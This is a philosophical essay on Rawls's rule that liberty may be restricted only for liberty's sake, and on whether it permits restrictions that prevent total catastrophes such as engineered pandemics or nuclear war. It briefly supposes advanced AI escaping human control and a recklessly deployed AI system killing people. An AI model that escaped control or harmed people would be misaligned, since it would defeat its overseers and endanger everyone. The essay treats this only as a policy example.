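# Restricting liberty to prevent a catastrophe that would end every liberty

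## Rawls's rule on restricting liberty and the problem of total catastrophe

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls set out a theory of what a just society owes its members, which he called justice as fairness. He offered it as an alternative to utilitarianism, the doctrine that judges institutions by how much welfare they produce overall. Rawls objected that utilitarianism leaves basic rights insecure, because a utilitarian would have to approve of taking some people's liberties from them if doing so raised overall welfare. His own theory forbids this through a rule called the priority of liberty, under which a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, and never to become richer or to raise the general welfare.

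Rawls had fairly ordinary trade-offs in mind, such as giving up some political rights in return for economic gains. A harder case is restricting liberty to prevent a catastrophe after which nobody would have any liberties. Such a catastrophe might be a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or advanced AI that escapes human control. Whether preventing one of these counts as "for the sake of liberty" depends on what Rawls meant by a basic liberty, a restriction, and the system of liberties as a whole.

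### The two principles and their order

Rawls argues for his principles by imagining an "original position" in which parties choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and social organization, but not the class, talents, religion or aims of the people they represent. Rawls thinks they would agree on two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the "most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that everyone else can have as well. The second allows inequalities of wealth and authority if they bring the greatest benefit to society's least advantaged members and attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

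Rawls gives priority to a list of particular basic liberties, not to liberty in general. The list includes political liberty (the right to vote and to hold public office), freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of thought, freedom of the person, the right to personal property, and the rule of law's protection against arbitrary arrest and seizure. In the revised edition, freedom of the person expressly includes freedom from physical assault, words missing from the 1971 list that a Pomona College course handout, *Rawls on Liberty* (2015), reproduces. The priority of liberty does not protect laissez-faire freedom of contract or a right to own means of production, because neither is on the list. Rawls kept the list short on purpose. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, Rawls (1981) warns that every addition risks weakening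 the protection of the most essential liberties and bringing back the unguided balancing that the priority was supposed to avoid.

Rawls puts the two principles in what he calls lexical order, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. A society has to satisfy the first principle before the second applies, so no gain in wealth can justify reducing the basic liberties. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, gives two examples of laws this forbids. One fines people for advocating racial bigotry, because bigoted employers keep talented people out of suitable jobs. Another punishes the preaching of asceticism, because a population of ascetics would trade and produce less, leaving less to redistribute to the poor. Both laws serve goals of Rawls's second principle, but the priority of liberty rules them out however large the benefit.

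### The priority rule and its two cases

In Rawls's final wording, "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". If everyone's liberty is reduced equally, "a less extensive liberty must strengthen the total system of liberties shared by all". If some people end up with less liberty than others, "a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to those with the lesser liberty".

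One of Rawls's examples of an equal restriction is restraining the violence of warring religious sects, which leaves everyone with less freedom but the same freedom as everyone else. His example of unequal liberty is the unequal political liberty of the eighteenth century, which he thinks might conceivably have been a permissible adjustment to the conditions of the time. In such cases he asks that the society be moving towards conditions in which the restriction is no longer justified. He refuses to extend this allowance to slavery, serfdom or religious intolerance, so he does not give all the liberties on the list the same weight.

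Rawls says in the lecture that the rule holds even when the people who share the greater sum of advantages are the same people whose liberties are restricted. A restriction that made everyone richer would not be justified on that ground. Rawls applies the priority of these liberties only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning social circumstances in which a society with the political will could effectively establish and fully exercise them.

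### How liberties give way to one another

No basic liberty is absolute, because basic liberties can conflict, as Rawls notes of freedom of speech and the right to a fair trial. Suppose a newspaper learns that the accused has confessed to the police, but the confession may be inadmissible because of how it was obtained. If the paper prints the story on the eve of the trial, jurors will read it and the accused may lose any chance of a fair hearing. A judge who orders the paper to wait for the verdict limits one basic liberty for the sake of another, which the rule allows. The rule would not allow the same order if the judge's reason were to protect the town's tourist trade.

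To decide how far such an order may go, Rawls tells lawmakers to ask which overall arrangement of liberties it would be rational for a "representative equal citizen", someone with the same rights as everybody else, to prefer. This citizen reads newspapers but might also stand trial one day, so could reasonably accept that some stories appear three weeks late.

Rawls also distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. A regulation orders how people exercise a liberty. Rules of debate, for example, regulate speech because not everyone can speak at once, and free speech would lose its value without some accepted procedure. A restriction reduces what the liberty protects, as a ban on arguing for some religious or political doctrine does. Each liberty also has a "central range of application", meaning its core uses, and Rawls assumes that under reasonably favorable conditions a society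 can secure the central range of every liberty at once. Holding back the confession until the verdict arguably leaves the core of free speech intact, but forbidding the paper ever to criticize the court's handling of the case would restrict that core.

Rawls's two texts differ slightly on how firmly to protect a liberty's central range. In *A Theory of Justice*, a society may limit a liberty even within that range when it conflicts with another basic liberty. In the lecture, lawmakers should keep the central range intact "so far as possible". The case for restricting core political speech to avert a disaster is therefore easier to make from the book.

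### The moral powers and the "fully adequate scheme"

In the lecture, Rawls bases the list of liberties on a conception of the person in which citizens have two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile. The political liberties and freedom of thought let citizens apply their sense of justice to their society's institutions. Liberty of conscience and freedom of association let them work out and follow a conception of the good. Rawls calls the remaining liberties, those of the person and of the rule of law, "supporting" because a society cannot properly guarantee the others without them.

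In the lecture, Rawls also changed the first principle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that greatest extent is a usable measure only in the simplest cases, and Rawls replaced "the most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme". He kept the new phrase in both of his later books, *Political Liberalism* and *Justice as Fairness*. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, compares the successive versions. Although the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* was published in 1999, it keeps the older wording because its text dates from 1975. In the preface, Rawls concedes that its account of liberty is "still not fully satisfactory" and refers the reader to the lecture.

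Rawls denies that there is anything to maximize in a system of liberties, even though describing it as more or less extensive suggests that we should want as much of it as possible. Nobody can maximize both moral powers at once, and it makes no sense to maximize one of them, say by counting how often people affirm their conception of the good. People also have particular aims and attachments, and exercising the moral powers is neither the only good in their lives nor the highest. A scheme is fully adequate when it secures for all citizens the conditions for developing both powers adequately and exercising them in a full and informed way.

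Under the older wording, someone defending a restriction meant to prevent catastrophe could try to show that it would make the total system of liberties larger over the long run. The later wording doesn't refer to a total that a restriction could enlarge. The lecture's statement of the priority of liberty also omits the clause about strengthening the total system, and it lets a society limit or deny a basic liberty only for the sake of one or more other basic liberties. The defender therefore has to name the liberties that the restriction protects.

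### Total catastrophe

Here, a total catastrophe means an event that permanently ends everyone's liberties. It could take any of the three forms that Ord (2020) distinguishes in *The precipice*, a work on existential risks, or threats to humanity's whole future: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Extinction alone would be too narrow a definition. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who analyse the worst outcomes of new technologies worry at least as much about various outcomes short of extinction that would be similarly bad.

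Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use Rawls's terms to define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. Asteroid impacts, nuclear holocaust and engineered pandemics qualify if they wipe humanity out, and so does a system of universal oppression from which humanity could never recover. They reason that people who are dead, or stuck forever in a dystopia, can neither judge the justice of their society nor pursue their own conception of the good. They also count AI whose values diverge from human ones as an existential risk, and use it as an example of a risk that is hard to grasp without technical knowledge.

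This definition is better for testing Rawls's rule than one based on deaths or lost welfare, because it measures the disaster by what the basic liberties are for. Two of the three forms, extinction and permanent subjugation, fit it easily, since extinction removes the people who hold the liberties and subjugation takes the liberties from them. Collapse fits less clearly, because survivors might still argue about justice and choose how to live. But for Rawls, a liberty is a pattern of public rules under which government and other people have a legal duty not to interfere. If no institutions uphold such rules and nobody can ever rebuild them, no one has the basic liberties in his sense, whatever they are physically free to do.

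The word "permanently" matters in all three forms. A society can recover its liberties after a horror such as a thirty-year dictatorship or a plague that kills a tenth of the population. After a total catastrophe, it could not recover them, or learn from the event and do better next time.

### The problem for the rule

Rawls never discussed existential risk, as Porter and Gibbons point out, so we have to apply his rule to a case he did not write it for. Suppose a government wants to forbid scientists to publish, or even discuss among themselves, a method for making a pathogen that could kill everyone. The ban restricts freedom of speech and thought, so the government needs a reason that the rule allows. The most obvious reasons are deaths, grief and economic ruin. The rule excludes economic ruin outright and does not obviously allow the other two. Yet if the pathogen escaped, the scientists'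 freedom to publish would disappear along with every other liberty. It would be odd for a rule that puts liberty first to forbid the one step that would preserve any liberty at all.

Saying that prevention always counts also has a problem, because a government could then defend almost any restriction by pointing to some risk, however remote. Ord's estimates, which Porter and Gibbons cite, range from roughly 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes together over the next century down to 1 in 1,000,000,000 for a stellar explosion, and the rule doesn't specify where between the two a danger becomes too small to matter.

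Rawls notes that lexical order works only if the earlier principle sets definite requirements that a society can meet, since otherwise the later principles never come into play. A first principle that demanded every possible reduction in the risk of catastrophe would never be satisfied, so the whole budget would go to asteroid defence and biosecurity before the least advantaged had a claim to anything.

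Rawls wrote that his priorities will no doubt fail in "the more extreme and tangled instances" of less than ideal conditions, and that society should try to arrange things so that the day of reckoning never comes. This advice favours prevention but leaves open how much liberty a society may give up for it.

The most direct reply is that preventing a total catastrophe is itself acting for the sake of liberty. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) similarly argues that whoever values freedom now has reason to value the freedom of future people, and that this can justify some restrictions today. Another reply is that life and bodily integrity are already on the list of basic liberties, so a measure against mass death protects ordinary liberties. Some would instead recognize security as a separate right, a claim on the state to protect life and body against serious threats. A stricter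 view holds that even grave danger alone does not justify a restriction while free institutions can still work and take the steps they need to preserve themselves. The rule's provision for unequal liberty suggests that some people might accept less liberty than others for the sake of prevention, and Porter and Gibbons's doubts about making equal votes a requirement of justice are relevant here. All of these views face a difficulty about risk, because the restriction is certain, the catastrophe is only possible, and Rawls's wording gives no method for comparing the two.

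## The view that preventing catastrophe is itself for the sake of liberty

On this view, Rawls's rule already permits the ban on publishing a method for making a deadly pathogen, because the ban gives up some freedom of speech to keep all the basic liberties in existence. The case for this can run almost entirely on materials from *A Theory of Justice*:

1. A society may restrict a basic liberty equally for everyone if doing so strengthens the total system of liberties that all citizens share.
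2. A restriction strengthens the total system if the system cannot survive without it and if it costs citizens less liberty than they would otherwise lose.
3. A total catastrophe would destroy the total system permanently.
4. Some restrictions are necessary to prevent a total catastrophe, and they cost citizens far less liberty than the catastrophe would.
5. Those restrictions strengthen the total system, so a society may impose them.

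The opening premise is half of Rawls's priority rule. The claim that some restrictions are necessary and comparatively minor is factual and holds for only some measures. (Real measures only make a catastrophe less likely, which raises a separate problem about comparing risks.) The philosophical argument depends mostly on the idea that preserving the system of liberties counts as strengthening it. Rawls never puts it in those words, but he relies on something like it whenever he defends a limit on liberty.

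### Public order and the armed sects

In section 34 of the book, Rawls argues that the state may limit liberty of conscience to protect public order and security because people need public order to pursue any aims, including their religious duties. Disorder therefore endangers everyone's liberty, including the believer's, and a limit that prevents it does not rank the state's convenience above faith. Rawls calls the government's right to keep order "an enabling right", one it needs in order to support the conditions in which people can live by their own convictions. He requires good evidence that order is at risk, but given that evidence, the limit serves liberty. If protecting public order justifies limiting liberty because the liberties depend on it, protecting the survival of society should too, since public order depends on society surviving.

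He defends constitutional limits on majority rule in the same way. A bill of rights takes some decisions away from the majority and so makes political liberty less extensive, but it presumably protects the other freedoms.

In section 38, Rawls explains why even a society of well-meaning people would want a body with the power to punish. Citizens who share a sense of justice may still suspect one another of not doing their part, and may then stop doing theirs. He finds it hard to imagine a voluntary income tax succeeding, for example. Penalties remove the grounds for suspicion, but the body that enforces them costs money and may wrongly interfere with people's freedom. Rawls measures that danger by how likely the interference is. Setting up such a body is rational "only if these disadvantages are less than the loss of liberty from instability". Apart from the monetary cost, he is weighing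 one loss of liberty against another, even though neither is certain.

In his harsh worked example, members of rival religious sects are collecting weapons and forming armed bands to prepare for civil strife. The government bans the possession of firearms and makes it a strict liability offence, so the prosecution need not prove guilty intent. If the police find a rifle in your house, the court convicts you unless you can show that somebody else put it there. Not knowing about the rifle is no defence, and neither is having taken reasonable care. The government rules out these usual defences on the grounds that they would make the law impossible to enforce.

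Rawls admits that this statute violates part of the rule of law, the precept that the law should punish people only for what they could have avoided. He still thinks the representative citizen might accept it as "a lesser loss of liberty", because armed bands threaten the average citizen's freedom far more than the chance of a wrongful conviction does. The penalties must not be too severe, however, because imprisonment is itself a drastic loss of liberty. He stresses that nobody has traded liberty for wealth, or one group's good for another's, because the statute protects the liberty of the same citizens it restricts.

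The statute goes further than many measures against catastrophe would, because it can punish someone who has done nothing wrong. If citizens may accept it to avert a civil war, from which countries have recovered, it is hard to see why they could not accept a ban on publishing one laboratory method to avert an event from which nobody would recover.

Unlike the sects, a biologist who wants to publish may have no unjust aims. Rawls treats responses to injustice and adjustments to natural limits as separate parts of his theory, but in both he argues from the standpoint of the representative citizen and allows limits on liberty only for liberty's sake. The biologist's innocence therefore affects what penalties would be fair, and perhaps how much evidence the government needs, but it does not remove the reason for the ban.

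A defender of the argument should base it on keeping a system of equal liberties in existence, not on adding up the liberties that billions of future people would lose through extinction. Adding them up would justify almost any restriction today, and Rawls rejects this way of reasoning when he discusses intolerant sects. He says that a society may curb such a sect when the society's security and free institutions are in danger, and that justice does not require people to "stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence". But he also says that this is not done to maximize liberty, and that a society may not suppress the liberties of some simply to give others more. The argument still holds under his later wording, because a defender who has to name the particular liberties that a restriction protects can name every one on the list.

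### Subjugation, collapse and extinction

Permanent subjugation fits the argument best. Rawls explains any liberty by reference to an agent, a constraint the agent is free from, and something the agent is free to do or not do. Under subjugation, the agents still exist and the constraints are obvious. A citizen deciding whether to accept a restriction compares a life with slightly less liberty to a life with none. But the preventive measures could themselves bring about subjugation. If a government monitors every private conversation to stop anyone from building the means to a permanent dictatorship, it has already built much of what a dictator would need. In Rawls's comparison in section 38, this danger counts against the restriction, and in a bad enough case it would outweigh the benefit.

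Whether a collapse of civilization qualifies depends on Rawls's distinction between liberty and the worth of liberty. Liberty is the set of rights that the system defines, and every citizen has the same ones. Their worth to a person depends on what that person can do with them, which varies with money, education and authority. A rich citizen and a poor one have the same freedom of the press, even if only the rich one can afford to start a newspaper.

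If a volcanic winter ruined harvests for good and left everyone destitute, but courts, elections and newspapers somehow carried on, it would greatly lower the worth of everyone's liberties without removing any of them. On a strict reading, the government could not have restricted a basic liberty to prevent it. If the same winter also destroyed the courts and elections beyond repair, the argument for restriction would apply. This distinction may seem odd, since starving survivors might not care much about it. A defender could answer that poverty this deep would soon make free institutions unworkable anyway. That is probably right, but the defender would have to show it, because on this reading poverty alone does not justify the restriction.

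Extinction is a harder case for this view, because it leaves nobody to be unfree. If a liberty needs an agent, one might argue that extinction eliminates those who have liberty without taking liberty from anyone. Extinction would then be a disaster because of the deaths, and preventing it would not be for the sake of liberty.

The debate over pandemics raises a similar puzzle about individual deaths. In *Freedom and Viruses*, Oberman (2022) deliberately adopts a narrow conception of freedom, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people make it impossible. Even on this conception, he argues, a death that other people cause is the most severe loss of freedom, because a dead person can do nothing, whereas a prisoner can still do some things.

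The obvious objection is that the dead do not exist and so cannot be unfree. Oberman compares this to Epicurus's argument that death cannot be bad for us because we no longer exist once we are dead. Epicurus based this on the idea that nothing can be bad for people unless they experience it. Oberman replies that even if this is true of well-being, it is false of freedom. People locked inside a building are unfree to leave even if they believe the doors are open. If people can be unfree without experiencing it, we lose the most obvious reason to think that they must still exist to be unfree.

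This reply works fairly well for people who are alive when the catastrophe comes, because they lose everything they could have gone on to do. It works less well for people who would then never be born, and would need Schmidt's argument for valuing the freedom of future people to cover them. On Oberman's conception, the cause of death also matters. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic restricts freedom because people bring it about, but an asteroid does not, because nobody imposes it. A natural virus restricts freedom once people spread it, and an AI disaster would presumably do so if its developers could have foreseen it.

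Rawls's own account of liberty provides a simpler and sufficient basis for the third premise. He treats a liberty as a structure of public rules, and no such structure remains in force when there are no people. Extinction therefore ends the total system of liberty, whatever its cause and whether or not we call the dead unfree.

Rawls also gives some sign that he would not treat death as neutral. He imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. He suggests that this slavery might be less unjust than killing the prisoners, provided that it is not hereditary and the masters do not treat the slaves too severely. In this example death is worse than slavery for the captives, but that does not establish that it is worse because it is a loss of liberty.

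The original position also supports this conclusion. Rawls describes the parties there as representing continuing lines of claims and wanting their descendants to have similar liberties. An event that ended every line would defeat that aim. Porter and Gibbons conclude that, on Rawls's own view, the parties would be greatly concerned to reduce existential risk. But this concern alone does not show that reducing the risk is for the sake of liberty, because the parties also care about wealth and opportunity. The account of liberty as a structure of rules connects the concern to the priority rule.

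### The objection that the rule would exclude nothing

People need food, medicine and a working economy to stay alive and free. If preventing death is for the sake of liberty, a government could apparently silence critics of its farm policy to protect the harvest, or ban a political party whose programme would slow growth. Every gain in welfare would count as a gain in liberty, so the priority of liberty would no longer rule out restricting liberty to increase welfare.

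Oberman's defence of lockdowns makes this worry more pressing. Following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, he argues that money confers freedom, because owners and the police can stop you from using goods you cannot pay for. A worker who loses a job in a recession therefore loses some freedom. If the priority rule protected freedom in this sense, economic growth would be a good reason for restricting speech.

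Rawls can answer this part of the objection with the distinction between liberty and its worth. Losing your wages reduces what you can do with your rights but takes none of them away. In *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties*, Davenport (1996) criticizes this as a priority of formal liberties over their worth. He doubts that Rawls's second principle can stop inequalities in the worth of liberty from growing, and proposes a weaker, conditional priority instead. There are good reasons to take the worth of liberty more seriously, but anyone who lets it justify restrictions needs some other way to exclude ordinary economic reasons.

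The distinction does not deal with starvation and disease, though, because they kill people. *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, a paper on the Covid-19 restrictions, shows how much follows from a principle of minimizing deaths. The state would have to cut speed limits drastically. It could require a spike on every steering wheel to encourage careful driving, as the economist Gordon Tullock once sarcastically suggested. It could also spend its entire museum and parks budget on fighting malaria abroad. If "for the sake of liberty" covered every measure that keeps people alive, it would have the same results.

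One reply is that only a total loss of liberty counts. A famine that kills some citizens, however terrible, leaves the system of liberties standing for the others, whereas a total catastrophe ends it. Nearly all ordinary policy on health and growth therefore falls outside this rule. The rule also gives the right answer about another example from *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, in which an irreplaceable heart surgeon wants to retire early although some patients will die as a result. Liberals would not force the surgeon to keep working, and the rule does not require them to.

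However, this is too strict as a complete account of the rule. Rawls allows the statute in his example of the armed sects, even though the civil strife they threaten would not be a total loss of liberty. The reply would also let a minister present almost any economic policy as a way of preventing extinction, by claiming, for example, that growth pays for asteroid defence or that hunger leads to nuclear war.

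A defender can block that move by requiring direct causation, but foreseeability seems a better test. The firearms ban acts directly on the weapons that the sects would use, whereas a growth policy affects asteroids only through a long series of later decisions. But the length of the chain cannot be what matters, because a published method for making a pathogen also does harm only through later decisions: someone has to read it, make the pathogen and release it. Oberman argues, in discussing who is responsible for an infection, that a long chain doesn't matter if the later steps were foreseeable. A doctor in Wuhan may therefore be responsible for infecting a bus driver in Lagos many months later. It is foreseeable that someone will misuse instructions for a weapon, but much less foreseeable that next year's growth will pay for the telescope that finds the asteroid.

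The reply with the clearest support in Rawls's text is that the restriction must be necessary. He allows a limit only if liberty itself requires it, because a worse loss of freedom would otherwise follow. A government can usually feed people and build hospitals through taxes and economic regulation, which restrict none of the liberties on his list, and it rarely needs to censor anyone to do so. But necessity is not enough on its own either. Forcing the heart surgeon to stay might be the only way to save those patients, and their deaths are entirely foreseeable, so that case is excluded by the scale of the loss instead.

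So the replies succeed only together. A government must show that the event would end the whole system of liberties, that it is a foreseeable result of what the government wants to restrict, and that no milder measure would prevent it. Few ordinary policies could meet all three conditions. The objection defeats the loose idea that whatever keeps people alive is for the sake of liberty, but not the numbered argument. Governments could still abuse the rule by exaggerating, since whether a restriction is justified now depends on whether their claims about catastrophe are true.

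### The lockdowns of 2020 and 2021

The Covid-19 lockdowns led philosophers to ask how far a liberal state may restrict liberty to prevent deaths. In *Quais os limites da liberdade na pandemia?* ("What are the limits of liberty in the pandemic?"), De Jesus (2021) applied Rawls's first principle to Brazil's Law 13.979 of 2020, which allowed the authorities to order isolation, quarantine, masks, compulsory tests and vaccination, and limits on travel. De Jesus chose Rawls as the test because such measures are easy to defend on a theory that puts the community first, and much harder to defend on one that puts individual liberty first.

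De Jesus concludes that the restrictions pass. The parties in the original position do not know whether the people they represent can work from home or must serve the public all day, or whether they are healthy or have weak immune systems. They would not choose a liberty so wide that it put those people's lives at risk. People do not always want the widest liberty even when they know their own interests. A light sleeper who enjoys parties may still vote against letting everyone in the building hold them until two in the morning. De Jesus adds that the restrictions protect liberty itself, because only the living can exercise it.

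This is a good argument against an absolute right to refuse health measures, but it does not settle how strict the measures may be. In his firearms example, Rawls compares the liberty a statute takes away with the liberty it protects, and takes the penalties into account. De Jesus sets aside whether harsh penalties are proportionate. The remark about the living, taken alone, would also justify the steering-wheel spikes.

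*Civil Liberties in a Lockdown* reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Liberals usually give civil liberties priority over saving lives, which is why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and why states do not impose quarantines every flu season. That priority seems to rule out lockdowns, but the paper considers whether a disaster clause might override it, citing Rawls's admission that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct" in general. Such a clause would apply only if the restrictions were short, did not target particular groups, produced large enough net gains in welfare, and were the mildest that would work.

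The paper doubts that governments had shown any of this. On duration, for example, it points out that the United States passed the Espionage Act in 1917 to deal with wartime spying, and that recent administrations have used it to prosecute suspected leakers. It concludes only that the arguments for lockdowns were too weak to explain their wide acceptance, not that states should never have imposed them. A disaster clause of this sort weighs welfare, so it suspends Rawls's rule during the emergency. The argument from liberty makes the more ambitious claim that the restriction satisfies the rule.

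Oberman comes closer to that claim, although he is not applying Rawls. He argues that lockdowns and viruses restrict freedom in much the same way. Someone who goes out during a lockdown may be fined and then be unable to do things the money would have paid for, and someone who goes out during an epidemic may fall ill and be unable to do things that require good health. A short lockdown of one town can increase freedom overall if the virus dies out there and the rest of the country escapes both the epidemic and further lockdowns. If a lockdown only slows the spread, it saves lives but also prolongs the epidemic, and its effect on freedom is harder to judge. A lockdown against the common cold would almost certainly take away more freedom than it protected. Oberman assumes for the sake of argument that lockdowns are effective and necessary, and does not offer a complete defence of them.

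None of this applies directly to Rawls's list, because the freedom Oberman counts includes anything money can buy. The rule may not even fully protect some of what the lockdowns restricted. Assembly is plainly a basic liberty, but movement and the choice of occupation are less clear, as Davenport notes, because Rawls both lists them separately among the goods that citizens need and includes them under the integrity of the person.

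Covid-19 was also never a total catastrophe. By May 2021, it had killed more than 587,000 people in the United States by the official count, but the country still had its courts, newspapers and elections. Defenders of lockdowns therefore had to compare one partial loss of liberty with another. Someone defending a measure against extinction can point to a far greater loss, but may be asking for a permanent restriction. Lockdowns could end when the virus receded, whereas a method for making a deadly pathogen stays dangerous for as long as anyone can use it.

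Oberman suggests another difference, though only as a hypothesis. Lockdowns are "reassuringly obnoxious", because they get in everyone's way and so create a large group of people who want them to end. Targeted measures such as location tracking bother fewer people, so a government may find it easier to keep them after the danger has passed. A permanent restriction on what a few hundred biologists or AI researchers may publish would be a targeted measure. Most citizens would never notice it, so they would have little reason to check whether the government still needed it or had begun to use it against its critics.

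## The view that life and bodily integrity are already basic liberties

A government that argues from the survival of the whole system has to show that every liberty is at stake. There may be an easier way to satisfy the priority rule. Rawls lets a society limit one basic liberty to protect another, and an engineered pathogen attacks people's bodies even if their courts and newspapers survive. If protection from bodily attack is itself a basic liberty, then a government that stops a biologist from publishing the method is doing much the same as the judge who made the newspaper hold back the confession. It does not have to prove that the whole system would end or settle whether the dead are unfree.

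All of this depends on a few short phrases in Rawls's lists of liberties, which he revised more than once.

### What the lists contain

In the revised edition, Rawls added freedom from psychological oppression, physical assault and dismemberment to his list of basic liberties, and he calls this protection "integrity of the person". He had already used nearly the same words in a 1974 reply to critics, which Nickel (1994) quotes in *Rethinking Rawls's Theory of Liberty and Rights*.

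In his 1981 lecture, Rawls lists the liberty and integrity of the person as a basic liberty, and says that slavery, serfdom and the denial of free movement and occupation violate it. None of these is a killing, but he offers them as examples, so the liberty is not limited to freedom from bondage. In *Justice as Fairness*, he specifies that he means both physical and psychological integrity, and nothing suggests that he ever excluded protection from assault.

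Rawls says that a political liberty such as the vote can be a basic liberty with full priority even if it matters mainly as a means of preserving other freedoms, provided that it is an essential means. The same should go for bodily integrity, which is one of the "supporting" liberties in the lecture, so it need not give way to the liberties it supports. Its supporting role does limit what it can justify, though, because a government that protected everyone's body by abolishing public debate would have destroyed much of what the protection was for.

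### Whether the liberty covers life

It would be absurd for a list of basic liberties to protect you from an attacker who cuts off your arm but not from one who cuts your throat, so killing by assault violates the integrity of the person. But a right to life might include much more, such as a claim to food and medicine or to protection from floods.

*Basic needs, principle of* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, points out that neither of the two principles in *A Theory of Justice* mentions a right to life. According to the entry, Rawls arguably implies one in the book's account of natural duties, which bind people regardless of their promises or offices. The duty not to harm others corresponds to a right not to be killed, and the duty to aid people in severe need, when the helper risks no great loss, corresponds to a right to subsistence.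 But a natural duty is not a basic liberty, so it cannot by itself justify restricting one.

Rawls later came closer to a right of this wider kind. In *Political Liberalism*, he says that another principle "may easily" come before the first principle of justice. It would require society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least as far as this is necessary for them to understand their liberties and use them fruitfully. *Types of Justice* (2018) notes that Rawls never formulates this principle and instead cites work by Rodney Peffer and Frank Michelman. In his 1990 reworking of Rawls's theory, Peffer ranks four principles by priority and puts everyone's "basic security and subsistence rights" first.

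If Rawls meant to adopt that ordering, preventing mass death would rank above the basic liberties, and a government would not need to describe it as protecting liberty. The principle would also reverse the strict verdict on the volcanic winter that left everyone destitute while courts and elections continued. A government could restrict a basic liberty to prevent such a winter, because starving citizens cannot use their rights.

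Rawls's remark that a principle "may easily" come first is weak support for this, especially since another philosopher supplied the principle's content. Citizens have to be alive to use their liberties, so some degree of security must be a basic need. But Rawls describes a minimum that a society can reach. If the principle required a society to remove every remaining threat to life before the liberties counted, they would never count. The principle therefore applies more readily to a famine than to a small chance of disaster in a country where everyone is now safe and well fed.

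Rawls does name a right to life in *The Law of Peoples*, his later book on international justice. It comes first in his list of the human rights that even a decent society without liberal institutions must respect, and he takes it to include security and the means of subsistence, citing the philosopher Henry Shue in support. He adds that these human rights are a proper subset of the rights that a liberal democracy secures for its citizens.

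It follows that a liberal democracy must secure the right to life, but not that this right is one of the basic liberties. Liberal democracies secure many rights that are not on Rawls's list, and he leaves it to legislatures to specify them. But his reason for including the human rights is that where a regime regularly violates them, there is only command by force and no social cooperation of any kind. He thinks of the basic liberties as part of the fair terms of cooperation, so they presuppose that people are not killing one another at will.

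So the texts support the claim that protection from being killed by other people is part of a basic liberty, but that survival as such is not.

### Weighing integrity against other liberties

With even the narrow claim, a defender of the ban on publishing the pathogen method can name a particular basic liberty that the ban protects, as the lecture requires. The ban then becomes an adjustment between free speech and bodily integrity, and we have to ask how much each matters in this case.

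Rawls answers such questions by looking at a liberty's "significance", meaning how essential it is to exercising the two moral powers, or to protecting their exercise, in two "fundamental cases". In one, citizens use their sense of justice to judge their society's basic institutions and policies. In the other, they form, revise and pursue a conception of the good over a whole life. He applies this standard to particular uses of a liberty as well as whole liberties. Libelling a private person, for example, has no significance for judging institutions, so the law can forbid it. The law can also forbid incitement to imminent violence because it disrupts democratic politics too much, but it must fully protect people who argue that a revolution would be justified.

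By this standard, the laboratory steps for making a pathogen deserve little protection, because citizens can decide whether the country's research laws are just without knowing those steps. An article accusing the health ministry of hiding laboratory accidents deserves strong protection, because Rawls expressly protects discussion of facts that bear on the justice of basic institutions. The case is harder when a biologist publishes the method to prove that the ministry's safeguards don't work. A law could perhaps require the biologist to omit the working details but allow the accusation. The biologist's career also matters under the second fundamental case, but losing one publication is far less serious than having to abandon science.

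Bodily integrity is highly significant in both cases, since the dead cannot exercise either moral power and people in constant fear of attack exercise both badly. The adjustment therefore seems to favour the ban if the danger is real.

Nickel has doubts about the standard itself. Political speech about foreign policy or the environment doesn't concern the justice of a society's own basic structure, so on Rawls's account it should matter less than speech about, say, the tax system. Nickel finds this implausible, and it is especially awkward here because much of the argument over how to prevent a catastrophe is about treaties, rival powers and the environment. A government that applied Rawls's standard strictly could give critics of its arms-control policy weaker protection than critics of its pension policy.

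Nickel also thinks that concentrating on two fundamental cases hides the importance of security, which matters because people need it for almost everything they do. He is right about how Rawls explains the value of security, but this makes little difference to the result, because people who need security for almost everything also need it in the fundamental cases.

### Misuse, recklessness and machines that nobody directed

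A liberty in Rawls's sense includes a legal duty on others not to interfere, so it is violated only when someone fails in that duty. Such a person is easier to find in some AI catastrophes than in others.

Suppose a group of people use an AI model to design a virus, then release the virus to kill as many others as they can. This is an assault on everyone it infects. The model is a tool, and the group violate their victims' bodily integrity as surely as if they had shot them.

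A reckless developer is different, because nobody means any harm. Suppose a company has good evidence that it cannot control a new system but runs it anyway because a competitor is about to release one, and the system kills people. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, offers a way to decide whether this violates a basic liberty. Freeman argues that Rawls's first principle should govern the part of tort law, the law under which people sue over wrongs done to them, that deals with wrongs against the person. These include assault and false imprisonment, but also some cases of carelessness, such as medical malpractice or a crash caused by a drunk driver. Freeman groups them together because they all damage the victim's capacity to exercise basic rights and take up opportunities.

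If Freeman is right, it doesn't matter that the company didn't intend to hurt anyone, just as it doesn't matter that the drunk driver didn't. But Freeman leaves product liability and business negligence to Rawls's second principle, which deals with the economy. Since AI systems are usually commercial products, this division, taken literally, would treat the death of everyone on earth as a matter for economic regulation if a commercial system caused it.

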